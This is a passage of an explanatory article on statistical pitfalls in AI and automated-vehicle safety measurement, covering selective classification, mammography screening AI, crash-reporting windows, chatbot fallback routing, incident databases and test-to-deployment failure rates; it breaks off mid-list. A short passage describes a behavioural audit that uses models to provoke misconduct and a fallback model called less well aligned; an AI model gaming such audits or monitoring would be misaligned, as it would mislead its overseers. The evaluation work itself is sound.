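Lowering coverage, the share of cases the AI decides itself, from 90% to 60% can halve the AI's reported error rate without changing the whole system's accuracy. People's error rate also falls, because they now get some easier cases. Selective risk, the AI's error rate on the cases it keeps, is therefore nearly meaningless without coverage, and the two together still do not measure errors on the deferred cases. Judging whether the AI improves on people also requires people's error rate on the cases the AI keeps.

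According to *Leveraging Uncertainty in Deep Learning for Selective Classification* (2019), Chow introduced the idea of letting a classifier reject cases, and looked for the best threshold given the costs of errors and rejections. El-Yaniv and Wiener later argued that the cost of a rejection is often hard to quantify, and studied the trade-off between risk and coverage directly. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Geifman and El-Yaniv applied this to image recognition. Their method could guarantee, with 99.9% probability, an error rate of 2% on the ImageNet test set while classifying almost 60% of the images, counting an error when the right label was not among the model's top five guesses. If a hypothetical second system handled the other 40% with a 10% error rate, the combined rate would be 5.2%.

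*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) names other properties worth testing, including whether a method keeps to its target coverage and whether it mostly rejects cases of one class. The balance between classes matters a great deal in screening, where few people are ill. If a hypothetical system keeps 90,000 of 100,000 scans and misses 60 cancers among those it keeps, its selective risk is only 0.07%, but if the 100,000 scans contain 600 cancers, it has missed a tenth of them.

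### Outcomes seen after only one decision

Calculating selective risk requires the right answer for every case the AI keeps. Often the outcome becomes known only after one of the possible decisions, which researchers call the selective labels problem. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) illustrates it with bail, which Kleinberg and colleagues studied in 2018. A court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear for trial only if a judge releases that defendant. Suppose judges release young defendants only when their families come to court, and the data do not record families. Young defendants will look safe in the data, and an algorithm that released all of them would perform worse than it did in testing. The same problem arises when people review an AI agent's actions, since nobody learns whether a blocked action would have caused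 harm.

Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, proposed a method called contraction, which uses the fact that some decision-makers are stricter than others. Suppose two hypothetical judges each receive 1,000 defendants at random. The lenient judge releases 900 and the strict judge releases 700. Contraction then works as follows:

1. Take the 900 defendants whom the lenient judge released. Their outcomes are known, and 120 failed to appear.
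2. Rank these 900 by the algorithm's predicted risk.
3. Remove the 200 with the highest predicted risk, as if the algorithm had jailed them. This leaves 700, the number that the strict judge released.
4. Count the failures among the remaining 700. Suppose there are 60.
5. Compare this with the strict judge, whose 700 released defendants had 80 failures.

At the same release rate, the algorithm has 60 failures per 1,000 defendants and the strict judge has 80. No step involves guessing what a jailed defendant would have done. (With only 1,000 defendants per judge, the approximate 95% interval for the difference runs from 2 more failures to 42 fewer, so a real study would need more cases.)

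The method needs judges who differ in leniency but receive comparable defendants, which random assignment ensures. It also needs a yes-or-no outcome that does not depend on which judge released the defendant. It can only evaluate algorithms at least as strict as the most lenient judge. It cannot test a release rate of 95% here, because nobody knows what the 100 defendants jailed by the lenient judge would have done.

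Those 100 also complicate the comparison at 70%. The calculation treats them as jailed, so it evaluates the lenient judge and the algorithm working together. Suppose the algorithm alone would have released 30 of them and jailed 30 others instead, 5 of whom failed to appear. Its total would then be between 55 and 85 failures, depending on the 30 unknown outcomes, so the algorithm could do worse than the strict judge. This range narrows as the algorithm agrees more often with the lenient judge about whom to jail.

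Without decision-makers of differing strictness, researchers usually have to assume that the data record everything that affected both the decision and the outcome. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives exact estimates under an assumption of this kind, combined with overlap. When the decision-maker had extra information, it gives bounds for certain measures of error instead. Overlap is often the less plausible assumption. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that if a case is so clear that every expert makes the decision that hides the outcome, no such case appears in the labelled data. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes newer methods that Ben-Michael and colleagues demonstrated on criminal justice data.

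### AI in German mammography screening

Cancer screening has selective labels too, because doctors usually confirm a cancer only in women they have called back for more tests. In one well-documented case from cancer screening, users' choices also made an AI system look worse than it was.

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, report the PRAIM study of 461,818 women screened at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists independently read each woman's mammograms. If either found something suspicious, they conferred with a senior colleague to decide whether to recall her. The AI was part of image-viewing software made by the company Vara. It tagged clearly unsuspicious exams as "normal", and its "safety net" alerted a radiologist who judged an exam unsuspicious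 when the AI rated it highly suspicious.

Each radiologist chose for each exam whether to use the AI viewer or the existing software. An exam counted in the AI group if at least one of the two radiologists submitted a report through the AI viewer, and in the control group otherwise. The worklist already showed the normal tags, and some radiologists read all the normal-tagged exams in the AI viewer and then switched to the other software for the rest. They had practical reasons for this. For example, the AI viewer at first could not enlarge all four images together, and annotations from different viewers were awkward to display in the conference.

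As a result, 59.4% of exams in the AI group had the normal tag, compared with 53.3% in the control group. Across both groups, radiologists found about 14 cancers per 1,000 exams without the tag and 0.2 per 1,000 with it. The switching therefore moved cancers into the control group, where finding them improved the results for reading without AI.

The researchers learned of this habit from feedback sessions during data collection and had to change their analysis plan. They adjusted for the AI's tag (normal or not) and the "reader set", the particular radiologists who read the exam. The tag is suitable for adjustment because the software assigned it before anyone chose a viewer.

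Their method, overlap weighting, starts from the propensity score e, which is the estimated probability that an exam with a given tag and reader set ends up in the AI group. Each AI exam gets a weight of 1 − e and each control exam a weight of e. Suppose a hypothetical reader set uses the AI viewer for 80 of 100 normal exams and 30 of 100 other exams. The weighted totals are:

| Hypothetical exams | e | AI group | Control group |
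|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged normal | 0.8 | 80 × 0.2 = 16 | 20 × 0.8 = 16 |
| Not tagged normal | 0.3 | 30 × 0.7 = 21 | 70 × 0.3 = 21 |

After overlap weighting, both groups have the same mix of exams. Exams count most when e is near 0.5, where radiologists often made either choice, and hardly at all when e is near 0 or 1. Inverse probability weighting, the more familiar alternative, would count a control exam with e = 0.99 as 100 exams, so a few unusual cases could dominate the result. This was a real risk in PRAIM because some reader sets almost always used the AI viewer and others rarely did. However, overlap weighting gives a result for the exams where both choices were common rather than for all screened women.

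The next table compares the raw rates with the published adjusted rates. The rows for the tag alone come from directly standardising the study's counts to the tag mix of all 461,818 women.

| Outcome per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected, raw | 6.4 | 6.0 | +8% |
| Cancers detected, standardised for the tag alone | 6.9 | 5.6 | +23% |
| Cancers detected, adjusted for tag and reader set | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%) |
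| Recalls, raw | 44.5 | 38.4 | +16% |
| Recalls, standardised for the tag alone | 46.6 | 36.4 | +28% |
| Recalls, adjusted for tag and reader set | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% (95% interval −6.5% to 1.7%) |

In the raw figures, AI found a few more cancers but with many more recalls. After the full adjustment, it found substantially more cancers with about the same number of recalls. The tag explains why the raw gain in detection was too small, but not the raw excess of recalls, which grows when only the tag is standardised. The excess disappears when the analysis also accounts for who read the exams, which suggests that radiologists who recall many women used the AI viewer more often.

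The detection result held up in several other analyses. Further adjusting for age, breast density, screening round and supervision left the increase at 17.6%, and adjusting for individual readers instead of reader sets gave 19.0%. In a placebo analysis, which applied the same method to a made-up intervention with no effect, the estimated difference was 0.8%. The interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, which allows a bias more than half as large as the reported benefit, so Eisemann and colleagues are too confident in taking this analysis to indicate that no confounding remained. Some of the researchers work for Vara, although the team has published its data and code.

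The safety net provides evidence that does not depend on the control group. Radiologists changed their minds after 1,077 alerts, and 204 of the women whose exams triggered those alerts had cancer. That is 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, close to the adjusted difference of 1.0 between the groups. Another radiologist also read each exam and might have caught some of these cancers, although the researchers write that they would have been missed without the alerts.

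Selective labels affect both groups, since nobody yet knew how many cancers all the readers had missed. The tag may also have influenced how closely radiologists looked. They found 20 cancers among the normal-tagged exams in the AI group, but would have found 36 at the control group's rate. The gap could be due to chance or a difference between readers, but it could also mean that radiologists trusted the tag too much. Later diagnoses should help to show which explanation is right. They should also show how much of the extra detection was useful, since much of it was ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of cancer that does not always become dangerous and whose rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000.

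The study also estimated what would happen if nobody read the exams the AI tagged as normal, which would give the AI a coverage of 56.7%. The whole system would still detect 16.7% more cancers than standard reading, with 15% fewer recalls. The detection figure includes the cancers that radiologists find in the deferred exams, so it is far more informative than the AI's low error rate on the exams it would keep.

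### Crashes just after a handover

When a person takes over from an AI system shortly before an accident, someone has to decide whether to attribute the accident to the person or the system. Tesla attributes such crashes to Autopilot or FSD under its five-second rule. Koopman quotes Tesla's explanation that drivers need time to recognise a hazard and take control.

The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, uses a longer period to decide which crashes companies must report. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) covers crashes in which the automation was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash began. "Engaged" includes an attempt to turn the system on, even if the car rejected it. For driver-assistance systems such as Autopilot, companies must report such a crash only if someone was killed or taken to hospital, an airbag went off in any vehicle, or a vehicle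 hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user.

With a longer window, more crashes count as automated and fewer as manual, which changes both rates. Suppose that people drive 100 million miles with a system on and 100 million with it off. Of the 435 crashes that occur, 100 happen with the system on, 20 happen less than five seconds after the driver turns it off, and 15 happen between five and 30 seconds after.

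| Window (hypothetical) | Automated crashes | Manual crashes | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| System on at impact | 100 | 335 | 0.30 |
| Five seconds | 120 | 315 | 0.38 |
| 30 seconds | 135 | 300 | 0.45 |

If only crashes in which the system was on at impact were counted, a system that handed control back just before every crash would have a perfect record. Tesla also counts crashes in which the system turned off within five seconds before impact, and has described this rule as a way to keep its statistics conservative. The rule is more conservative than counting only crashes with the system on at impact, but it may still miss crashes caused by earlier mistakes, such as steering into the wrong lane ten seconds before impact.

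But a 30-second window also includes crashes unrelated to the system. If drivers in the example turn it off 10 million times and travel at 60 mph, they cover a total of about 4.2 million miles between 5 and 30 seconds afterward. At the ordinary manual crash rate, they would have about 13 crashes in that period anyway, so the 15 observed are hardly more than expected. In the first five seconds, they would have about 3, compared with 20 observed. A five-second window would therefore capture most of the crashes linked to the handover in this example. Real handovers often happen at freeway exits and in other risky places, so the comparison would have to use manual driving in similar places.

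An analysis that counts crashes after a handover as automated driving should also count the miles driven in that period. Counting the 30 seconds after each deactivation as automated driving adds 5 million miles to that total, and the last rate ratio in the table falls from 0.45 to 0.41. NHTSA's window is reasonable for its purpose of finding possible defects, because investigators can discard irrelevant crashes later, but it is less suitable for calculating rates. If companies published crashes by the number of seconds since deactivation, readers could choose the window themselves.

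### Requests that change models

Chatbots can also hand over hard cases, often in the middle of a conversation. OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would route some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. The company says its reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the switch is temporary and applies message by message.

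OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes classifiers that send high-risk cybersecurity requests from GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small share of traffic and acknowledged that some harmless requests would be rerouted too. Anthropic has a similar system called fallback. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, flagged cybersecurity requests to Claude Opus 5.5 can go to Opus 4.8, and flagged biology requests to Opus 5. The conversation then stays with the weaker model unless the user switches back. Customers using Anthropic's API get fallback only if they set it up.

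These rules affect any safety rate calculated from real use. If a company attributes each incident to the model that wrote the answer, the main model looks safer because its most dangerous requests go to the fallback model, which then looks worse. With Anthropic's rule, the fallback model also gets every later message in the conversation, including harmless ones, so its incident rate per message may fall again. A harmful exchange could begin with one model and end with another, which raises the same problem as a crash after a handover. Grouping conversations by the model the user first selected would at least keep the hard ones in that model's count.

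Capability tests show how large the effect can be. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes independent tests of Claude Fable 5, whose classifiers diverted or refused many questions about biology and cybersecurity. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the score was 93.18% when the older Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Across the tester's whole suite, the two scores were 75.14% and 74.92%. Counting refusals as failures can therefore barely change an overall score but greatly change scores in the domains where the safeguards operate.

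The article also includes a check on whether the cases a model keeps are easier. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed without fallback. GPT-5.5, a model from OpenAI, passed 23.8% of those tasks and 24.0% of the full set. The tasks Fable 5 kept were about as hard for GPT-5.5 as the full set, which is evidence against selection by difficulty. Tasks diverted to Opus 4.8 had a pass rate of 17.6%, and the combined rate was 22.0%.

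Published safety rates often describe a single model rather than the product people use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two configurations of a model with the same weights. Fable 5.1 is the public version and has extra safeguards, while Mythos 5.1 has fewer and is available only to vetted users. Anthropic ran its standard tests with harmful requests on Mythos 5.1, which gave undesirable answers to single requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. The model handled harmful requests better when testers used it through the Claude website, where the system prompt (standing instructions that precede every conversation) includes safety instructions. Results with those instructions are closer to what the public gets, but they are a less direct measure of the model itself.

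Anthropic also repeated its behavioural audit, which uses other models to try to provoke misconduct, with the classifiers and fallback turned on. This version had about 720 investigations per model, compared with about 4,100 in the main audit. Fallback caused what the company calls "minor regressions" on several measures because it passed some conversations to a less well aligned model. That model was also less able to provide dangerous help, so a higher rate of bad answers does not necessarily mean more harm. The card states which configuration each test used, so readers can distinguish the model's results from the product's.

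Even an audit of the full product does not show how often it gives bad answers in ordinary use, because the audit includes a much larger share of harmful requests. Suppose the main model gives 2 bad answers per 1,000 requests it keeps, and the fallback model gives 20 per 1,000 requests it receives. If the product diverts 40% of requests during an audit, its overall rate is 9.2 per 1,000. If it diverts 1% in ordinary use, the rate is about 2.2, although neither model has changed. Readers could calculate the product's rate for their own mix of work if the developer published separate rates for kept and diverted requests, along with the share of real traffic it diverts.

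## Incident counts with missing exposure and uneven reporting

Calculating a rate for kept or diverted requests takes both a count of incidents and a measure of exposure. Public records of AI incidents often supply only the count, and only for incidents that somebody noticed and reported. Such a count is the product of three factors:

Recorded incidents = exposure × incident rate × recording probability

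Only the incident rate concerns safety, but a change in any factor changes the count. Suppose a chatbot has 100 recorded incidents in its first year. The other rows show what might happen in its second year.

| Hypothetical year | Conversations, millions | Incidents per million | Share recorded | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 | 20 | 50% | 100 |
| Use doubles | 20 | 20 | 50% | 200 |
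| Incident rate doubles | 10 | 40 | 50% | 200 |
| Reporting becomes complete | 10 | 20 | 100% | 200 |
| Incident rate doubles, reporting halves | 10 | 40 | 25% | 100 |

Three of the possible second years have 200 recorded incidents, but the chatbot became more dangerous in only one of them. In the last row, it became twice as dangerous and the count stayed the same. Dividing by the number of conversations removes the effect of growth, but the result is still the incident rate multiplied by the share of incidents recorded, so a decline in reporting still looks like a gain in safety.

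### Crash reports under the Standing General Order

All three factors have changed in the federal record of automated-vehicle crashes, which NHTSA has compiled since 2021 under its Standing General Order. The order applies to 106 named manufacturers, developers and operators, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*. Car owners and independent dealers do not have to report crashes. Companies have five days to report a serious crash, such as one that sent somebody to hospital or set off an airbag. For automated driving systems (Level 3 and above), they must also report crashes in which a vehicle was towed away within five days, and many lesser crashes by the middle of the following month.

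The duty to report a crash begins when a company has notice of it, which can come from the car itself, a customer's complaint, a news article or a lawsuit. Robotaxi operators usually learn of a crash quickly and in detail. Cars with driver assistance mostly belong to private owners, and some send their manufacturer little data. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer with advanced telemetry (data that cars transmit automatically) may report more crashes than one that relies on conventional channels. Suppose two carmakers each have 100 reportable crashes. If one learns of 90 from telemetry and the other learns of 30 from customers, the first looks three times as dangerous. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, argues that many companies have drastically underreported crashes.

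Some crashes also appear in the file more than once. Under the earlier rules, the car's manufacturer, software developer and operator could each have to report the same crash, and each could then file updates. NHTSA warned that the total number of reports "is not a meaningful safety metric". For a study of crash types, Jang reduced 3,773 filings on automated driving systems to 2,668 incidents. Jang dropped 437 superseded versions and eliminated 363 more filings by merging reports of the same crash. The other 305 excluded filings concerned crashes in parking lots or lacked confirmation that the automation was on. With duplicates in the file, the last factor in the formula becomes the average number of records per incident, which can exceed 1.

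No company has to tell NHTSA how many vehicles it has or how far they drive, so NHTSA publishes the counts without adjusting them for exposure. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) describes the order as an early-warning mechanism for safety defects that was not designed for normalised comparisons. The missing mileage does little harm to that purpose, because one alarming crash can justify an investigation however many miles the fleet has driven, but it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to rank companies.

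Mileage alone would not be enough for a ranking either. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) discusses the reports California required from companies testing automated cars, which gave test mileage and the number of times the automation disengaged. Companies chose their own routes and differed in how they reported, so their disengagement rates were not comparable.

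### The threshold change of June 2025

Until 16 June 2025, companies had to report every crash of an automated driving system that caused any property damage. Now a crash without a more serious outcome must be reported only if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated vehicle struck another vehicle or an object. NHTSA wanted to filter out many incidents in which another vehicle hit a stationary automated vehicle, because reports of minor damage seldom helped its investigations. It also stopped requiring reports of driver-assistance crashes solely because a vehicle was towed away.

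The change made one kind of crash less likely to be recorded, which affects the mix of recorded crashes as well as their number. Suppose a hypothetical fleet has 100 minor crashes with other vehicles, and the other vehicle hits the automated car in 80 of them. The automated car hits the other vehicle in the remaining 20. If half of the 80 cause no more than $1,000 of damage and are no longer reportable, 60 reportable crashes remain. The share in which the automated car hit the other vehicle rises from 20% to 33% with no change in driving.

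Waymo (2025) calls the new rule "asymmetric" and stopped comparing its rate of crashes involving any damage or injury to a human benchmark. It expected no effect on its counts of airbag deployments, injuries or police-reported crashes. The order supports this for airbags, since companies must report every deployment. The effect on counts of slight injuries is less clear, because a passenger's sore neck does not itself trigger a report unless the passenger goes to hospital. A few such cases could drop out of the federal file.

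After further exclusions, Jang's file has 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024 (about 20 a month) and 1,622 from January 2025 to August 2026 (about 81 a month). Reported crashes rose even though the narrower rule applied to most of the later period. The growth of robotaxi fleets is the obvious explanation.

Waymo publishes its mileage, so its recorded incident rate can be compared before and after the change. Teoh and colleagues' data contain 372 driverless Waymo incidents through 2024, most too minor for a police report. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, counted Waymo crashes in the same four metropolitan areas from June 2025 to April 2026 and estimated the mileage from Waymo's published totals.

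| Period | Recorded Waymo incidents | Miles, millions | Incidents per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 to December 2024 | 372 | 50 | 7.4 |
| June 2025 to April 2026 | 648 | 116 | 5.6 |

The count rose by 74%, but the recorded rate fell by 25%. The new threshold could explain the whole fall if it removed about 30% of the slight incidents, which is plausible.

Other differences also make the comparison rough. The later count may include cars with a person behind the wheel. Phoenix, where Waymo has the fewest reports per mile, also provided a smaller share of the later miles. Reweighting the later rates to the earlier mix of cities gives about 4.7 incidents per million miles, 36% below the earlier rate. But Jang divided the mileage between cities according to their shares of Waymo's total since the service began, which probably gives Phoenix too many recent miles. Airbag crashes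 would be a better guide to changes in safety, because NHTSA kept airbag deployment as a trigger for reporting.

### The 2017 claim about Autosteer

A regulator that has mileage data can still get the exposure wrong. In January 2017, after investigating a fatal crash involving Autopilot, NHTSA reported that the crash rate of Tesla cars had dropped by almost 40% after the installation of Autosteer, a component of Autopilot. The figure covered all miles before and after installation, whether or not drivers were using the system. NHTSA published neither the crash counts nor the mileage. Quality Control Systems, a research firm, requested them, but NHTSA refused, saying disclosure would probably cause Tesla "substantial competitive harm". The firm sued and received the data in November 2018.

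Quality Control Systems Corp.'s *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019) reconstructs NHTSA's calculation. NHTSA had divided 86 airbag deployments by 64.8 million miles before Autosteer was installed, and 192 deployments by 235.9 million miles after. The rates were 1.33 and 0.81 deployments per million miles, a 39% reduction.

However, the data did not directly give each car's mileage at installation, only the last odometer reading before it and the next one after it. For many cars, one or both readings were missing. The table leaves out 135 cars with other gaps in their records, but they hardly affect the totals.

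| Odometer readings around installation | Cars | Deployments before | Miles before, millions | Deployments after | Miles after, millions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both present and equal | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 | 64 | 52.8 |
| Both present, with a gap between them | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 | 45 | 63.2 |
| Only the later reading | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 |
| Neither reading | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 |

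NHTSA counted missing miles as zero. The last two rows contain 18 deployments before installation but no miles, which inflates the pre-installation rate. The cars in the second row covered about 59 million miles between the two readings, 2.6 times the mileage NHTSA counted for them before installation, but NHTSA assigned those miles to neither period.

Simple corrections remove most or all of the reduction. Leaving out the cars with no earlier mileage shrinks it from 39% to 11%. Splitting the 59 million unassigned miles evenly between the two periods then turns it into an increase of about 4%. Even that split may understate the increase, because the unassigned miles were concentrated among cars with the least recorded driving before Autosteer was installed.

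Only the 5,714 cars in the first row, 13% of the total, have complete mileage. Their rate rose from 0.76 airbag deployments per million miles before Autosteer to 1.21 after, an increase of 59% (approximate 95% interval 4% to 143%). This is weak evidence that Autosteer made driving more dangerous, because the cars with complete records may have differed from the rest, and the data omit cars wrecked before they could receive Autosteer, which lowers the earlier rate. Quality Control Systems declined to vouch for the data.

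Another problem is that some of the earliest miles predate automatic emergency braking and other safety features, so those features, rather than Autosteer, could account for part of any later improvement. NHTSA could have compared these cars with Teslas of the same models that never had Autopilot, but it did not ask for data on them.

By May 2018, before it released the data, NHTSA was describing its own assessment as "cursory". Its investigator and reviewer did not respond when Quality Control Systems invited them to discuss the findings, and Tesla did not publicly object to the release. The replication does not support the 40% claim, but the data are too poor to establish the opposite.

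### Inferring exposure from the cars that get hit

When mileage is unavailable, researchers can sometimes infer it from the crashes. The method, called quasi-induced exposure, treats vehicles that did not cause a crash as a sample of the traffic. If drivers run into whichever car happens to be in front of them, a fleet that travels twice as far will get hit about twice as often. Write a for the rate per mile at which a fleet's cars strike others, and b for the rate at which others strike them. Then

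Striking crashes / struck crashes = (miles × a) / (miles × b) = a / b

Comparing how often a car strikes another with how often it is struck doesn't require knowing the miles driven, because both counts come from the same miles. Jang made this comparison for rear-end crashes of driverless cars between 2021 and 2024 that caused a visible injury, a tow or an airbag deployment. The automated car was the striking vehicle 0.121 times as often as it was the struck one (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23), or about once for every eight times it was struck. For human drivers the ratio is 1, because a rear-end crash between two cars has one striking car and one struck car.

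If other drivers hit automated cars as often per mile as they hit human-driven ones, then automated cars run into the car in front 88% less often. But other drivers may hit a car more often if it brakes abruptly. If they hit automated cars twice as often per mile, the reduction would be 76%, and if four times as often, 52%. The difference would disappear only if they hit automated cars more than eight times as often, or about four times at the upper end of the interval.

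Jang tested the assumption by comparing how often automated and human-driven cars were stationary at impact. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, 65% of the automated cars were stationary, compared with 6% of the human-driven ones. In rear-end crashes the figures were 52% and 65%, so Jang found no sign of the bias there. This is a weak test because a car that brakes too sharply may still be moving when another hits it.

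Mileage provides a stronger check. Teoh and colleagues used it to find a 91% reduction in Waymo's rate of rear-ending other vehicles, close to the 88% inferred without mileage in Jang's comparison. The two studies share many crash reports, since Waymo accounts for 79% of the driverless incidents in Jang's comparison, but they measure exposure differently.

Crashes in which the automated car strikes another vehicle and crashes in which it is struck must also be equally likely to enter the data. NHTSA's asymmetric threshold violates this condition for minor crashes after June 2025. Jang's estimate uses earlier crashes, but tow-aways raise a similar problem. Operators often tow an automated car whatever the damage, so a light knock from behind can be counted as a serious crash. The ratio ranged only from 0.077 to 0.150 across different definitions of a reportable crash, which suggests that this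 problem is small.

Finally, someone has to decide which car struck the other. The recorded points of contact showed that the automated car was the striking car in 26 crashes, but a language model that read the operators' own descriptions identified only 7 of them. Jang therefore relied on the points of contact.

The same study also compares the mix of crash types, which needs no measure of exposure. Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers, with a ratio of 0.19 to 0.56 depending on the definitions. For crashes in which one car turned across another's path, the ratio was 0.23 to 0.46. A smaller share does not imply a lower rate. If a fleet has 10 single-vehicle crashes and 90 others, and the others double, the single-vehicle share falls from 10% to 5.3% even though the number of single-vehicle crashes stays the same.

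### Databases of AI incidents

For AI systems in general, public databases such as the AI Incident Database rely heavily on news coverage. An incident enters such a database only if somebody notices the harm, a journalist or another source reports it, and an editor finds the report. The recording probability is the product of these chances:

| Hypothetical incident | Somebody notices | A source reports it | An editor finds it | Recording probability |
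|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, at a famous company, reported in English | 90% | 80% | 90% | 65% |
| Minor, at a small company, reported in a language the editors do not read | 30% | 5% | 20% | 0.3% |

If severe and minor incidents were equally common, the database would contain more than 200 severe incidents for each minor one. Real records also overrepresent severe incidents, according to *The Watchtower Imperative*. Press attention also changes over time. After a widely reported case of harm from a chatbot, journalists may look for similar cases, and the count can rise even if the chatbots haven't changed.

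Lin and colleagues add that a system with more users can accumulate more failures without being less reliable. Ranking companies by their number of database entries would therefore partly measure how popular and newsworthy they are. The entries can still show that a type of failure has happened, and they give developers cases to test for. If editors check each entry and remove duplicates, the total is also a minimum for the number of incidents.

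Mandatory reporting could reduce dependence on the press, but current requirements do not provide exposure data. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Neither law requires an incident report to state how much people used the model. NHTSA's Standing General Order has the same gap. The agency left the order's requirements unchanged in May 2026 and plans to make them a permanent regulation.

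### Estimating the incidents that two databases missed

Capture-recapture estimates the number of unrecorded cases from the overlap between two lists. Biologists use it to count animals, by marking the ones they catch and seeing how many of a second catch already have marks. Suppose one hypothetical database lists 200 incidents, another lists 150, and 60 appear in both. The first database contains 60 of the second one's 150 incidents, or 40%. If it also contains 40% of all incidents, the total is 200/0.4 = 500. In general,

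Estimated total = (incidents in list 1 × incidents in list 2) / incidents in both

The two lists together contain 290 different incidents, so about 210 would be missing from both.

The estimate requires the lists to be independent, so that an incident in one is no more likely than any other to be in the second. Databases that draw on the same newspapers violate this. Suppose there are 1,000 incidents and the press covers 300 of them. One database lists 60% of the covered incidents, the other independently lists 50%, and neither lists any of the rest. The databases contain 180 and 150 incidents, with 90 in common, and the formula gives 180 × 150 / 90 = 300, the number the press covered. The other 700 incidents have no effect on the estimate.

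Dependence can also make the estimate too high. Since June 2025, only one company generally has to report each crash under the Standing General Order, so an analyst who treated a carmaker's reports and a software developer's reports as independent lists would find very little overlap and infer a large number of unreported crashes. The estimate also rises if the analyst fails to recognise that two entries describe the same incident. In the example with 500 incidents, missing half of the 60 matches would double the estimate to 1,000.

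With a third list, analysts can model the dependence between particular pairs of sources, but they still cannot account for incidents that no source could have recorded. Most public sources on AI incidents depend on the press, so the result is better read as a minimum than as an estimate of the total, provided that incidents are matched well across the lists.

### Traffic outside monitoring

Developers' own logs record far more than the press does, but they can also leave out some use. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, have offered some business customers zero data retention, under which the developer does not keep prompts and answers after processing them. Automated filters can still check a request as it arrives, but staff cannot later search these conversations for incidents the filters missed.

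Excluding this traffic can cause two errors. Suppose a developer handles 100 million requests, can review 80 million of them and finds 400 incidents. The rate in the reviewed traffic is 5 per million. Dividing the 400 incidents by all 100 million requests gives 4 per million, which is too low even if the excluded customers are just like the others. NHTSA made the opposite mistake with Autosteer when it counted crashes without the corresponding miles. The second error arises if the excluded customers differ from the others, because the rate of 5 per million may then be wrong for the traffic as a whole.

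Dividing the count by the reviewed requests alone fixes that error, but the excluded customers may also have a different incident rate. They could be careful companies with strict privacy rules, or they could use the model for riskier work. The total would be 420 incidents if their rate were 1 per million and 1,400 if it were 50 per million. A developer that publishes an incident rate should therefore say what share of its traffic it could review and which kinds of customer make up the rest.

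## From ordinary use to rare, high-stakes tasks

Even a developer that could review all of its traffic would learn little about dangerous tasks, because ordinary use contains few of them. By contrast, developers fill test sets with prompts that tend to cause failures, so a model fails on them far more often than in everyday use.

OpenAI's results show how large the gap can be. Before releasing a model, the company runs it on Challenging Prompts, a test set of real user prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, give failure rates for the model GPT-5.4 both on these prompts and in ChatGPT:

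| Type of disallowed content | Failures per 100,000 Challenging Prompts | Failures per 100,000 ChatGPT replies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 6,700 | 110.2 | 61 |
| Hate | 5,700 | 39.0 | 146 |
| Harassment | 21,000 | 63.4 | 331 |
| Violence | 16,900 | 13.7 | 1,234 |
| Extremism | 0 | 4.6 | 0 |

Failures involving violence are 2.5 times as common as failures involving sexual content on the test set, but an eighth as common in ChatGPT. The ratio of the test failure rate to the ChatGPT failure rate is therefore about 20 times as high for violence as for sexual content, so no single conversion factor can turn test results into everyday rates.

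Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a review of 210 safety test sets, suggest multiplying the failure rate for each topic by the share of real prompts on that topic. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, failed to refuse 19.4% of test prompts about violence and extremism and 15.2% of those about sexual content. In WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, these topics made up 0.79% and 5.93% of prompts. Multiplying gives about 150 failures per 100,000 prompts for violence and extremism and 900 for sexual content. (The paper prints 1,150 and 120, which do not follow from its formula.)

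This calculation standardises by topic, but it assumes that test prompts are as hard as ordinary prompts on the same topic. Challenging Prompts would violate that assumption, because OpenAI chose them for having caused failures.

### Replaying past conversations

OpenAI's deployment simulation avoids the problem by taking its prompts from ordinary use. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

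1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
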